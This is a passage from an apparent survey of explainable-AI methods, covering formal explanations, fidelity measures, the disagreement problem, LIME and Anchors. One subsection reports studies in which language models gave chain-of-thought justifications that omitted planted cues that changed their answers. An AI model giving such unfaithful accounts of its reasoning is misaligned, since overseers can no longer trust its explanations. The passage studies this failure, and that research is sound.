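Critics of heuristic methods often direct their objections at model-agnostic methods in general. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, lists "model-agnostic explanations" as one of three myths of the field, arguing that the sets of features these methods report are mostly insufficient for the prediction. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) attributes the problem to the fact that the methods observe the model's output on only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Speith, who has no stake in formal methods, also thinks that unfaithful explanations are mostly a problem of model-agnostic methods, because these methods do not consider the model's internals.

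If a model has 46 yes-or-no features and someone claims that six of them guarantee the output, the other 40 can still vary in 2⁴⁰ ways, about a trillion. A person who can only query the model has to try every one to verify the claim, since a black box might do anything on an untried input. If a feature can take infinitely many values, no number of queries is enough without some further assumption about the model. Someone who has the model's formula can instead give it to a solver, which may rule out all the counterexamples at once. The solver needs a logical representation of the model, so Ignatiev and colleagues had to devise a new one when they moved from neural networks to models made of many small decision trees.

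But the argument covers only one type of claim, and the limits it describes are practical. When the input space is small, queries can prove the same thing as a solver. In the two-feature model, (1,1) and (1,0) are the only inputs with feature 1 at 1, and querying them returns 1 both times, which proves that feature 1 is sufficient. Querying (0,1) returns 1.5, so the output isn't the same for all inputs and feature 1 can't be dropped from the set. These three queries establish the abductive explanation without any access to the tree.

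Claims that some input exists are easier to prove than claims about many inputs. Létoffé and colleagues define a *contrastive explanation* as a smallest set of features that can change the output when the other features keep their values. One input altered only in those features is enough to prove that the set can change the output, and anyone who can query the model can check it. Proving that no smaller set would work requires proving a claim about many inputs.

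Another approach keeps the logic but limits the guarantee to a sample of inputs. *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses explanations that are exact for the sample and require only the model's outputs on it. If the sample is the whole input space, they coincide with abductive explanations. The value of this guarantee depends on the sample. If it contains only (1,1) and (0,0), feature 2 alone counts as sufficient for the output 1, because the sample lacks (0,1), where feature 2 is also 1 but the output is 1.5. Létoffé and two colleagues, including Marques-Silva, call these explanations "model-agnostic" and describe them as a rigorous alternative to Anchors. Marques-Silva had earlier listed model-agnostic explanations among the myths, but here the term refers to a rigorous kind.

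Access to a model's internals does not make a method rigorous. Grad-CAM uses a network's activations and gradients, but its heat map does not guarantee which parts of the image determine the output, so Marques-Silva counts such heat maps as non-formal. Speith's view that model-specific methods "fare better" may be right on average, but he gives no measurements. One of the works cited for the problem of unfaithful explanations is also a test of heat maps.

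Using a model's internals can add a problem that model-agnostic methods avoid. Two networks may compute exactly the same function with different layers, and Grad-CAM can then return different heat maps for them. Abductive explanations are model-specific only in how they are computed, which usually requires the model's formula. They are defined by the model's inputs and outputs alone, so models that compute the same function always have the same abductive explanations.

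Model access and guarantees are only loosely related. For a large model, a proof that covers the whole input space generally requires access to the model, but access provides no guarantee until someone uses it to prove a defined claim.

### Which dimensions are independent

Innani and colleagues call stage, applicability and scope independent, meaning that a method's position on one axis doesn't fix its position on the others, but this is slightly too strong for stage and applicability. By their own definitions, a built-in explanation is part of the model's computation, and a model-agnostic method uses only inputs and outputs, so no explanation can be both. Scope is independent of the other two, since local and global methods exist in every row of the first table. Even when axes are independent, methods can be spread unevenly across them. In pathology, Innani and colleagues find that most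 methods are post hoc, model-specific and local.

Stage doesn't determine whether an explanation has a guarantee, either. A readable decision tree describes its own behavior exactly, but Schwalbe and Finzel also include "self-explaining" models, which produce an explanation as an extra output. One of them is an image classifier with a second network that writes a justification in English. Training encourages this network to write sentences that distinguish the predicted class from others, but nothing ensures that a sentence names the features the classifier relied on. Abductive explanations, by contrast, are post hoc, and each comes with a proof.

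Scope also doesn't determine whether a method offers guarantees. LIME and abductive explanations both explain one output, but only abductive explanations carry guarantees. TREPAN and a readable tree both describe a whole model, but TREPAN's tree may disagree with the model it imitates. Guarantees are therefore a separate dimension, though in practice they are closely tied to model access.

### Why guarantees rarely have a dimension of their own

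Taxonomies sometimes touch on whether explanations are true of the model. Sheh and Monteath's "source" dimension comes close to this. An explanation is "introspective" if its information comes from the process that produced the decision, and a "post hoc rationalisation" if it comes from another system or from watching the model as a black box. They hold that probing is generally the only way to find where a rationalization deviates from the model. Abductive explanations fit poorly into this scheme because a separate solver computes them after training, but it works from the model's own formula and its proof rules out any deviation.

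More often, researchers treat fidelity, the degree to which an explanation agrees with the model, as something to measure after classifying the method. Schwalbe and Finzel list it among the metrics. Speith proposes it as a new dimension, but only in the closing discussion, and describes it as a continuum. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* took its methods from one group of surveys and the desirable properties of explanations from another. This separation makes sense for fidelity because a reader can tell from a description of LIME that it is local and model-agnostic, but its fidelity varies with the model, the instance and the settings.

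Before running anything, a taxonomist can look up whether a method has a guarantee, meaning a proof that its outputs satisfy a definition. Even perfect measured fidelity doesn't establish a guarantee, because a surrogate might agree with the model on every tested input and still have no such proof.

Timing may partly explain the omission. *Logic-Based Explainability* says formal XAI emerged in 2018 or 2019, and the latest surveys reviewed by Speith and by Schwalbe and Finzel are from 2021. A column with "none" for almost every method would not have helped people choose. Schwalbe and Finzel's closest entry is "satisfiability", which requires only that a solver could process the explanation, and their summary table contains no method for computing abductive explanations.

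A yes-or-no label would also hide what is guaranteed. For the instance (1,1), the abductive explanation guarantees that feature 1 is sufficient over all four inputs. The explanation from the two-input sample guarantees that feature 2 is sufficient, but only within that sample. Exact SHAP scores are guaranteed to satisfy their axioms, but they are not guaranteed to identify sufficient features. All three would be labeled "yes". Marques-Silva and his collaborators, who do make guarantees their main division, avoid this problem by counting only logical guarantees.

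## Fidelity, or whether an explanation matches the model

Most explanation methods come without a proof, so researchers usually test their explanations by experiment for *fidelity*, also called faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines fidelity as how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does with a given input. Researchers can measure it in many ways, and these measures often rank the same two explanations differently.

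### Accuracy, truth and plausibility

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the model, including the model's mistakes, while accuracy is how often predictions are right. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) measures both for rule sets that imitate models made of many trees. It scores the rules' predictions against the true labels for accuracy, and against the model's predictions for fidelity, using the same formulas. If a bank's model wrongly refuses ten good borrowers, a rule set with perfect fidelity also refuses them. A rule set that approved them would be more accurate but less faithful.

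Fidelity is also different from truth about the world, as the asthma rule in the pneumonia project showed.

*Plausibility* is the degree to which an explanation convinces people. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that some common tests of heat maps measure plausibility rather than fidelity, because they check whether the highlighted area falls inside a box that people drew around the object. Suppose a network recognizes boats by the water around them. A correct heat map would highlight the water and fail this test, while one that highlighted the boat would pass. Users often rely on plausibility too. In the practitioner survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% compared explanations with expert knowledge, while only 35.3% used a quantitative measure. An expert can judge whether an explanation makes sense, but one that makes no sense may still accurately describe a bad model.

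### Same outputs, different workings

An explanation can match a model's outputs without matching the process that produces them. For example, two different decision trees can compute the two-feature model. Tree A tests feature 1, outputs 1 immediately if its value is 1, and otherwise tests feature 2. Tree B always tests feature 2 and then feature 1. The trees agree on all four inputs, and for the instance (1,1), feature 2 makes no difference to the output of either. However, the claim that the model did not test feature 2 for this instance is true only of tree A, and nobody can find this out by submitting inputs and recording outputs.

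Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that people could define fidelity in competing ways. One definition would call an explanation faithful if it describes steps in the model's internal computation, and another if removing the features it names lowers the model's score. The eight measures they analyze all use only the model's outputs. Outputs are enough for a loan applicant who wants to know what to change, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model used a protected characteristic may have to examine its internal computation.

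### Comparing a surrogate with the model

For a surrogate model g, the obvious measure is its error against the original model f. LIME looks for a surrogate with a small error near the instance. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, write this error as

Σ π(x′) · (f(x′) − g(x′))²,

to which LIME adds a penalty for complicated surrogates. The sum runs over altered copies x′ of the instance, and the weight π(x′) is larger for copies that resemble it more. If the outputs are categories, researchers can simply count how often f and g agree.

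A small error shows that the two functions agree on the inputs in the sum, but they may still rely on different features. If the people with high incomes in a bank's records are exactly those with long job tenure, a surrogate that uses only tenure can match every decision of a model that uses only income. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) cites experiments by Guidotti that show the danger of focusing on this kind of fidelity. Methods that return rules missed some of the features in the correct rules as the number of features grew, and methods that score features overlooked relevant ones or gave them the wrong weight.

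### Deleting and inserting features

A list of important features makes no predictions, so researchers test it by altering the input. Let s(x) be the model's score for the class it predicts, such as that class's probability, and let R be the set of features that the explanation names. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

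A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the score falls when the features disappear, and a low sufficiency value, because the features alone preserve the score. If the explanation ranks all the features, researchers can delete them one after another, starting with the most important. Writing S(k) for the top k features, the area under the resulting *deletion curve* is roughly

the average over k of s(x without S(k)),

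and smaller is better. An *insertion curve* starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the features in the same order, so a larger area is better.

Yeh and colleagues' measure, *infidelity*, also tests the size of each feature's score. It treats the scores φ as a prediction of how much the output will change when somebody subtracts a perturbation I from the input:

infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))².

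All these measures require a decision about what deletion means and which deletions to try. In the two-feature model, suppose that deleting a feature means setting it to 0, and that the output is the score. Deleting feature 1 from the instance (1,1) raises the output from 1 to 1.5, so its comprehensiveness is −0.5. Deleting feature 2 changes nothing, so its comprehensiveness is 0. The measure therefore ranks feature 2 above feature 1, because it counts only a fall in the score as evidence of importance. Counting only falls makes sense for the probability of a class but not for an arbitrary number. If the size of the change counts regardless of direction, feature 1 ranks higher.

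Infidelity has a similar problem. If the test deletes one feature at a time, scores of −0.5 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2 predict both changes exactly, so infidelity is 0. If the test also deletes both features together, and all three deletions are equally likely, infidelity rises to 4/3, because deleting both lowers the output by 1.5 where these scores predict a rise of 0.5. The best possible scores for this second test are 1/6 for feature 1 and 2/3 for feature 2, with an infidelity of 4/9. The tester's choice of deletions, made before looking at any explanation, therefore determines whether the best scores give feature 2 no weight or four times the weight of feature 1.

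### When deletion creates unfamiliar inputs

When gray patches replace the important pixels in an image, a network may misclassify it because the evidence is gone or because the network wasn't trained on images with gray patches. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large the second effect can be. A network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, fell from 76.68% to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels in each image were replaced with a constant color. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify the images was still there.

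Deletion tests still show how the network responds to damaged images. Their results are therefore valid evidence for a claim about the whole input space, such as the claim an abductive explanation makes, but poor evidence about which pixels the network relies on in ordinary photographs.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) proposes training the network a little further on images with random parts missing, and removing no more during the test than during this training. This makes the test images similar to ones the network was trained on, but the network tested is slightly different from the original. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness to require both that the scores predict, within a set tolerance, the effects of altering the input, and that the model's training covered inputs altered in that way. By this standard, a deletion test of an ordinary network usually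 can't establish fidelity.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' own remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They compute a heat map for every training and test image, replace the top t percent of pixels with the average color, and train a new network from scratch on the altered training images. The result is

A(t) = the new network's accuracy on the altered test images.

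They then do the same with randomly chosen pixels. If the heat maps highlight the informative pixels, A(t) should be lower for the highlighted pixels than for the random ones.

Hooker and colleagues applied this to 18 ways of ranking pixels on three image datasets, training five networks for each condition. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and *guided backpropagation* (a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network) did no better than random selection. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy versions of a heat map, did far better.

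The new network may not work like the original one. If two features carry the same information and the original network used only one of them, deleting that feature may leave A(t) unchanged, because the new network learns to use the other. Hooker and colleagues recognized this limitation and tried several values of t, hoping to see a sudden drop once all the features carrying the same information were deleted.

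A heat map can also do well on ROAR without reflecting the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each image without using a network to choose which half. After retraining, accuracy was 71.0% when they deleted scattered pixels but 28.2% when they deleted a single random rectangle. ROAR thus favors heat maps that highlight compact areas. Blurring a heat map makes it more compact and can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons.

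Song and colleagues also construct a case with two independent yes-or-no features, where the correct label always equals the first. One explanation method highlights whichever feature the model relies on, and another always highlights the first feature. ROAR scores the second method higher, even though it ignores the model, because removing the feature it highlights always removes the information about the label.

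### Randomizing the model's weights

A much cheaper check asks only whether a heat map depends on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. Writing E(x; θ) for the heat map of image x under the learned weights θ, and θ′ for the partly random weights, they measured

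the similarity of E(x; θ) and E(x; θ′),

using rank correlation and measures of how alike two images look. If the similarity stays high, the map can't be reporting much of what the network learned. In a second test they trained networks on shuffled labels and checked whether the maps changed.

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation changed little no matter how many layers were randomized. Some heat maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines the objects in an image without a trained network. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The maps still looked like the bird in the photograph after several rounds of randomization, but the rank correlation of the signed scores had dropped to about zero almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that judging heat maps by eye can be misleading.

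Later work made the test look less decisive. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that pure noise gets nearly the best possible result on a common version of the test, because two unrelated noise patterns have little similarity. They also argued that a faithful map should partly survive randomization. For example, if the lower layers, whose weights are still intact, don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so the lake should stay blank in the heat map. In their deletion tests, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, whereas the randomization test ranks plain gradients higher. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the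 label. The test can still catch a method that ignores the model entirely, but it is a poor way to rank the other methods.

### Testing the measures on known models

Researchers can test a fidelity measure by applying it to an explanation they already know to be correct. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) did this with decision trees in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*. The trees estimated a number that depended on how many circles, squares and crosses a small synthetic image contained. For each image, the researchers treated the pixels the tree had tested as the correct explanation, weighted by a standard measure of how useful each test was during training. They computed four fidelity measures on 2,000 images with black backgrounds and 2,000 with textured ones.

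| Measure | Perfect value | Mean, black background | Mean, textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | about 86 million |

The first two measures correlate the importance of the deleted pixels with the change in output, while region perturbation is based on a deletion curve. The lower correlations on textured images are consistent with the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because black patches stand out less on a black background than on texture. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the measures is reliable enough for real use.

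The experiment supports this less firmly than it seems to, because it assumes the explanations should have received perfect values. A pixel's weight reflected its usefulness in training, which needn't match how much deleting the pixel changes the output. Even complete knowledge of a model may not produce perfect values, since no pair of scores for the two-feature model had zero infidelity once the test deleted both features together. Still, the measures differed so much that a user who ran only one could have reached almost any conclusion.

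Tan and colleagues tested explanations against what is known about the data. In one example, the correct output is x₁·sin(x₂), and a third feature is irrelevant. That feature is random noise during training, but in the test they make it follow the output. LIME and SHAP tended to credit such irrelevant features. However, the formula describes the data, not the model, which may have learned to use the third feature slightly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a safer procedure by Bastings and colleagues. They plant a word in training texts as a shortcut to the right label, verify that the trained model relies on it, and then check whether an explanation method ranks the word near the top.

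### The disagreement problem

Fidelity matters more because different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all considered the raw scores of different methods incomparable. They cared whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same sign.

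The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, *feature agreement*, is the share of top features that two explanations a and b have in common:

|top k features of a ∩ top k features of b| / k.

A stricter measure, *rank agreement*, counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. The study then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on criminal justice records, loan applications, news texts and photographs.

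For a neural network trained on the criminal justice data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. Feature agreement on the top five was higher, but that data has only seven features, so any two top-five lists must share at least three. On the news texts, rank agreement for the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. On the photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole patches of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

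In a separate study, 25 people from universities and companies saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction and said which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option, and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and 32% were based on intuition, which amounts to choosing by plausibility.

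Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of respondents resolved such conflicts with arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how. This figure covers only the 14 participants who had encountered them in their own work. Seven used personal rules, five didn't know what to do, and two suggested measuring fidelity.

### Why fidelity scores have not settled the conflicts

Those two people would have needed to choose a fidelity measure, and the measures can also disagree. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity will, in at least one case, rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

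Suppose a bank approves anyone with high income or high savings, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only income gets a perfect score on sufficiency, because high income alone secures the approval. It gets the worst score on comprehensiveness, because the bank would still approve the applicant without the high income. Both scores are correct, but they differ because naming income can mean either that it was enough for approval or that the decision depended on it, and a list of features doesn't specify which.

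Shanklin and colleagues therefore think that the search for the one correct measure is misguided. They write fidelity measures in the common form

fidelity = 𝒜 over comparisons ω of ℓ(ω).

Each ω is an altered input to compare with the instance, ℓ scores the model's response according to what the explanation is supposed to mean, and 𝒜 combines the results, usually by averaging. All three choices need to be justified for the purpose at hand.

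American lenders that refuse credit must send the applicant a notice stating the principal reasons. The official guidance requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so an invented but convincing reason is illegal. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among groups of related features. The result depends on the reference, and the guidance accepts comparison either with all applicants or with those at or slightly above the passing score. An applicant who falls furthest behind one group in income and the other in credit history would receive a different reason depending on the comparison.

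This argument explains why measures that use only outputs disagree, and it gives users a better option than collecting more scores, but they need to know what they want the explanation to claim. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 44.1% of respondents listed not knowing how to check the quality of explanations as one of their difficulties.

### Language models' accounts of their own reasoning

A language model can write out its reasoning step by step before it answers, in a text known as a *chain of thought*. The fidelity of this text is especially hard to measure because it describes a process, so matching the model's outputs isn't enough, and because language models write fluently whether or not the description is right. The text can also influence the answer that follows, so it is partly an explanation and partly a step in the computation.

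Researchers can test an explanation by planting a cue in the prompt and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. For example, they can make (A) the correct option in every worked example. If this makes the model switch its answer to (A), but its reasoning discusses only the content of the question, the explanation omits something that changed the answer. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) reports that Turpin and colleagues found this failure in two early models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which gave misleading justifications and did not acknowledge the biases in their prompts. This kind of test can expose an omission, but it can't show that an explanation is complete, because one that mentions the planted cue may still misdescribe everything else.

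Other tests alter the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. In *early answering*, researchers cut the text short, and in the *filler tokens* test they replace it with meaningless symbols. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the text. If the answer changes, the text influenced it, but may still poorly describe how the model used it.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) tested seven such measures on two fairly small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The experimenters edited facts stored in the models, so they knew which of two prepared explanations fitted the edited model. They then checked how often each measure rated that explanation higher. Guessing would score 0.50. None of the seven beat that for both models on all four tasks, and on questions that require combining several facts, none was significantly better than guessing.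 Some did well on particular tasks. For example, a test that paraphrases the reasoning was significantly better than the others at object counting, and one that compares SHAP-style scores for the answer and the explanation did well at fact checking.

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) states that there is still no "gold metric" for cases where nobody knows the model's underlying reasoning. It examines whether training a model to improve on one measure of faithfulness also improves it on others, and recommends using several measures because the gains don't always carry over. Even if they did, the measures could all miss the same flaw, so their agreement would not prove that the written reasoning is faithful.

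## Local approximation with LIME and Anchors

LIME and Anchors explain a single model output by altering the input many times and recording how the output changes. LIME summarizes the results in a linear formula, while Anchors uses an if-then rule.

### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME is based on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one instance.

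Suppose a model estimates the probability that an online post is about atheism. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the post by deleting randomly chosen words, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original post. The formula predicts the model's output from the presence of at most K words, and LIME reports their coefficients as scores. For images, it grays out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

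In symbols, the explanation of instance x is the surrogate g, from a class G of simple models, that minimizes

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

L is LIME's weighted squared error, and Ω is its penalty for complexity, which for linear surrogates is zero if at most K coefficients differ from zero, and infinite otherwise. The weight of an altered copy z is

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x,z)² / σ²),

where D is a distance and σ is the width of the neighborhood. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

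The user, or whoever wrote the software's defaults, must therefore choose the pieces to switch off, how to sample copies and how many, the distance measure, the kernel width, the class of surrogates, and K. Some choices rule out a good explanation. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no set of image patches can explain a model that calls any sepia-toned photograph "retro".

In a test on readable models that used at most ten features per instance, LIME's explanations included more than 90% of those features. A second test used a classifier deliberately trained to be bad, on photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group took a second look without explanations,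 but the change is large. Both tests check whether LIME finds the right features, not whether its scores have the right size or sign.

### LIME on the two-feature model

For the instance (1,1), the altered copies are the model's four possible inputs. A copy's weight is multiplied by q for each feature that differs from the instance, so (1,1) has weight 1, (1,0) and (0,1) have weight q, and (0,0) has weight q². q is close to 1 for a wide neighborhood and close to 0 for a narrow one.

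If all four inputs count equally (q = 1), the best linear fit is

g = 0.5·x₁ + 1·x₂.

This formula misses each of the four outputs by 0.5 and accounts for about 56% of their variation (R² ≈ 0.56). Feature 2 looks twice as important as feature 1, although changing feature 2 doesn't change the output for this instance. If the user had asked for only one feature, LIME would have reported feature 2.

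For other widths, the scores are

feature 1: 2q/(1+q) − 0.5

feature 2: 2q/(1+q).

Each feature's score is a weighted average of its effects at the two values of the other feature. Raising feature 2 from 0 to 1 changes the output by 0 if feature 1 is 1, and by 2 if feature 1 is 0. Raising feature 1 from 0 to 1 changes the output by −0.5 if feature 2 is 1, and by 1.5 if feature 2 is 0. As the neighborhood narrows, inputs that differ from the instance lose weight, and the scores approach 0 for feature 2 and −0.5 for feature 1.

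| q | Weight of (0,0) | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 1/3 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.32 | 0.18 |
| Near 0 | Near 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

The top and bottom rows both have a clear meaning. The top row contains the average effects over all inputs, as in a partial dependence plot. The bottom row contains the effects of changing one feature of this particular instance, as in an ICE curve. The rows between them mix the two, and it is hard to say what the mixture measures. At q = 1/3, feature 1 gets a score of zero, although it guarantees the output by itself.

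Choosing σ by the quality of the fit doesn't work either. The weighted error, 4q²/(1+q)², keeps falling as the neighborhood shrinks, because a linear formula can match any three of the four outputs exactly. Someone has to decide which changes to the instance matter and set σ accordingly.

### Widths and bins in practice

The second row of the table corresponds to the default width in LIME's public software for tabular data, which *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives as √(0.75d) for d features. With this width, even a copy that differs from the instance in every feature keeps about 51% of the full weight, regardless of the number of features.

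The software also divides each continuous feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. For each altered copy, it picks a random bin for every feature and then a value within that bin. The surrogate's only inputs are whether each feature stayed in the instance's bin.

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that as the number of copies grows, the scores converge to values given by an explicit formula. They also proved that features the model never uses get a score of zero, apart from sampling noise. The first result implies that LIME's scores vary between runs partly because it uses too few copies.

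For a linear model, LIME's scores are proportional to the model's coefficients, but the constant of proportionality can be zero. In one experiment on a linear model with ten features, changing the number of bins from four to five pushed every score close to zero. The instance then lay in the middle bin of each feature, where the effects of moving to the other bins cancel out on average. On a dataset of wines, the sign of a score depended on the kernel width. In an earlier analysis, Garreau and von Luxburg had advised users not to take the values of LIME's scores too seriously.

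They nevertheless consider the wide default satisfactory, because the scores shrink to zero and behave erratically when the neighborhood is small. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), which gives the default as ¾√d, objects that a neighborhood this wide isn't truly local. Both points are fair, since a wide neighborhood stabilizes the scores partly by making them less specific to the instance. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* proposes a surrogate that fits better at every width tested. For a random forest on diabetes data, it cut the typical error from 0.072 to 0.009 at a width of 0.1. A better fit in a given neighborhood is useful, but it doesn't determine which neighborhood to use.

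Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, describe a problem similar to the two-feature one, but with more features. Their model is a weighted sum of features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is negative, and of features 3 and 4 when it is positive. For an instance where feature 6 is negative, features 3 and 4 have no influence, yet LIME can give them nonzero scores, even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact. This is compatible with the theorem about unused features, because the model uses features 3 and 4 for other inputs. They suggest dividing the input space into regions where the same features matter, and measuring importance within each region.

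### How Anchors works

A reader of a LIME explanation also can't tell which other inputs it applies to. In *Anchors* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin discuss a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. For "This movie is not bad", LIME gives the word "not" a positive score. Applying this score to a sentence containing "not good" would be misleading. An anchor for "This movie is not bad" is the rule that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the model's output is "positive". The rule doesn't cover sentences that lack either word.

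To find such rules, the method needs a distribution D that generates altered copies of the instance. For text, D replaces words with similar ones, and for tables it draws values from a dataset. A rule A has two properties:

precision(A) = the probability that a copy z drawn from D has f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A

coverage(A) = the probability that a copy drawn from D satisfies A.

The user chooses a precision threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each stage it keeps the ten most precise candidates, using most of its queries on candidates whose precision is hard to tell apart. It accepts a rule once a statistical lower bound on its precision exceeds τ, and returns the accepted rule with the highest coverage.

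In the two-feature model, suppose D makes all four inputs equally likely. The rule "feature 1 is 1" covers (1,1) and (1,0), which both have output 1, so its precision is 1. The rule "feature 2 is 1" covers (1,1) and (0,1), whose outputs are 1 and 1.5, so its precision is 0.5. Anchors therefore returns "feature 1 is 1", which is also the abductive explanation.

### What the guarantee covers

Anchors comes with a statistical guarantee:

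P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Ribeiro and colleagues set δ to 0.05. The outer probability is over the random samples drawn during the search, since an unlucky sample can make an imprecise rule look precise. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of the method, calls this kind of guarantee "probably approximately correct".

Even when the guarantee holds, up to 5% of the matching copies may have a different output. The guarantee covers only copies drawn from D, so it doesn't show how often the rule fails for real applicants, unless D resembles them, or whether the rule holds over the whole input space. A rule can meet the guarantee and still have a counterexample, as Ignatiev and colleagues often found when they checked rules with a solver. Meeting the guarantee also doesn't mean that every condition in the rule is necessary or that no other rule has higher coverage.

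A different D can change which rule Anchors returns. Suppose that D sets feature 1 to 0 in 4% of copies and, independently, feature 2 to 0 in 2%. The rule "feature 2 is 1" then has a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.98, while "feature 1 is 1" still has a precision of 1 but a coverage of 0.96. Both pass the threshold, so Anchors would return the rule with higher coverage, "feature 2 is 1", even though feature 2 has no effect on this instance's output. The guarantee would still hold, because feature 1 is 1 in almost every copy under this D.

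Ribeiro and colleagues applied anchors to test data from three real tabular datasets, with three models each. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, falling slightly below the 95% target in two of the nine cases. Applying LIME's formulas to the same data gave 65.7% to 81.0%, although nobody recommends using LIME so far from the instance being explained. The anchors were often narrow, with an average coverage between 1.1% and 28.6%. They can also become very long near a model's decision boundary. For one person whom an income model placed just above the boundary, the anchor needed nine conditions.

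A study with 26 students found a similar trade-off, and Anchors seems to have helped them mainly by showing them when not to make a prediction. After one explanation of the income model, students with an anchor chose to predict only 43.1% of cases, but all of those predictions were correct. With LIME, they predicted 89.2% of cases and were right 68.3% of the time. After a second explanation, the LIME users were slightly more accurate (89.9% against 87.4%).

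### Local function approximation

LIME's problem with neighborhoods turns out to be common. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods all do a version of what LIME does. Each one finds the linear surrogate g that minimizes

the average, over copies drawn from a neighborhood Z of the instance, of a loss ℓ(f, g).

*Local function approximation* explains a model by fitting a simpler surrogate to it in a neighborhood of an input. Methods differ in how they define that neighborhood and in whether the surrogate has to match the model's outputs or its gradients.

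| Method | Neighborhood | What the surrogate matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Copies with features switched off, weighted by nearness | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | The same copies, with weights from game theory | Outputs |
| Occlusion | On/off patterns that each single out one feature | Outputs |
| C-LIME, a variant for continuous features | The instance plus random noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | The instance plus random noise | Gradients |
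| Plain gradient | The same, as the noise shrinks to nothing | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | The instance multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | The same, with the number close to 1 | Gradients |

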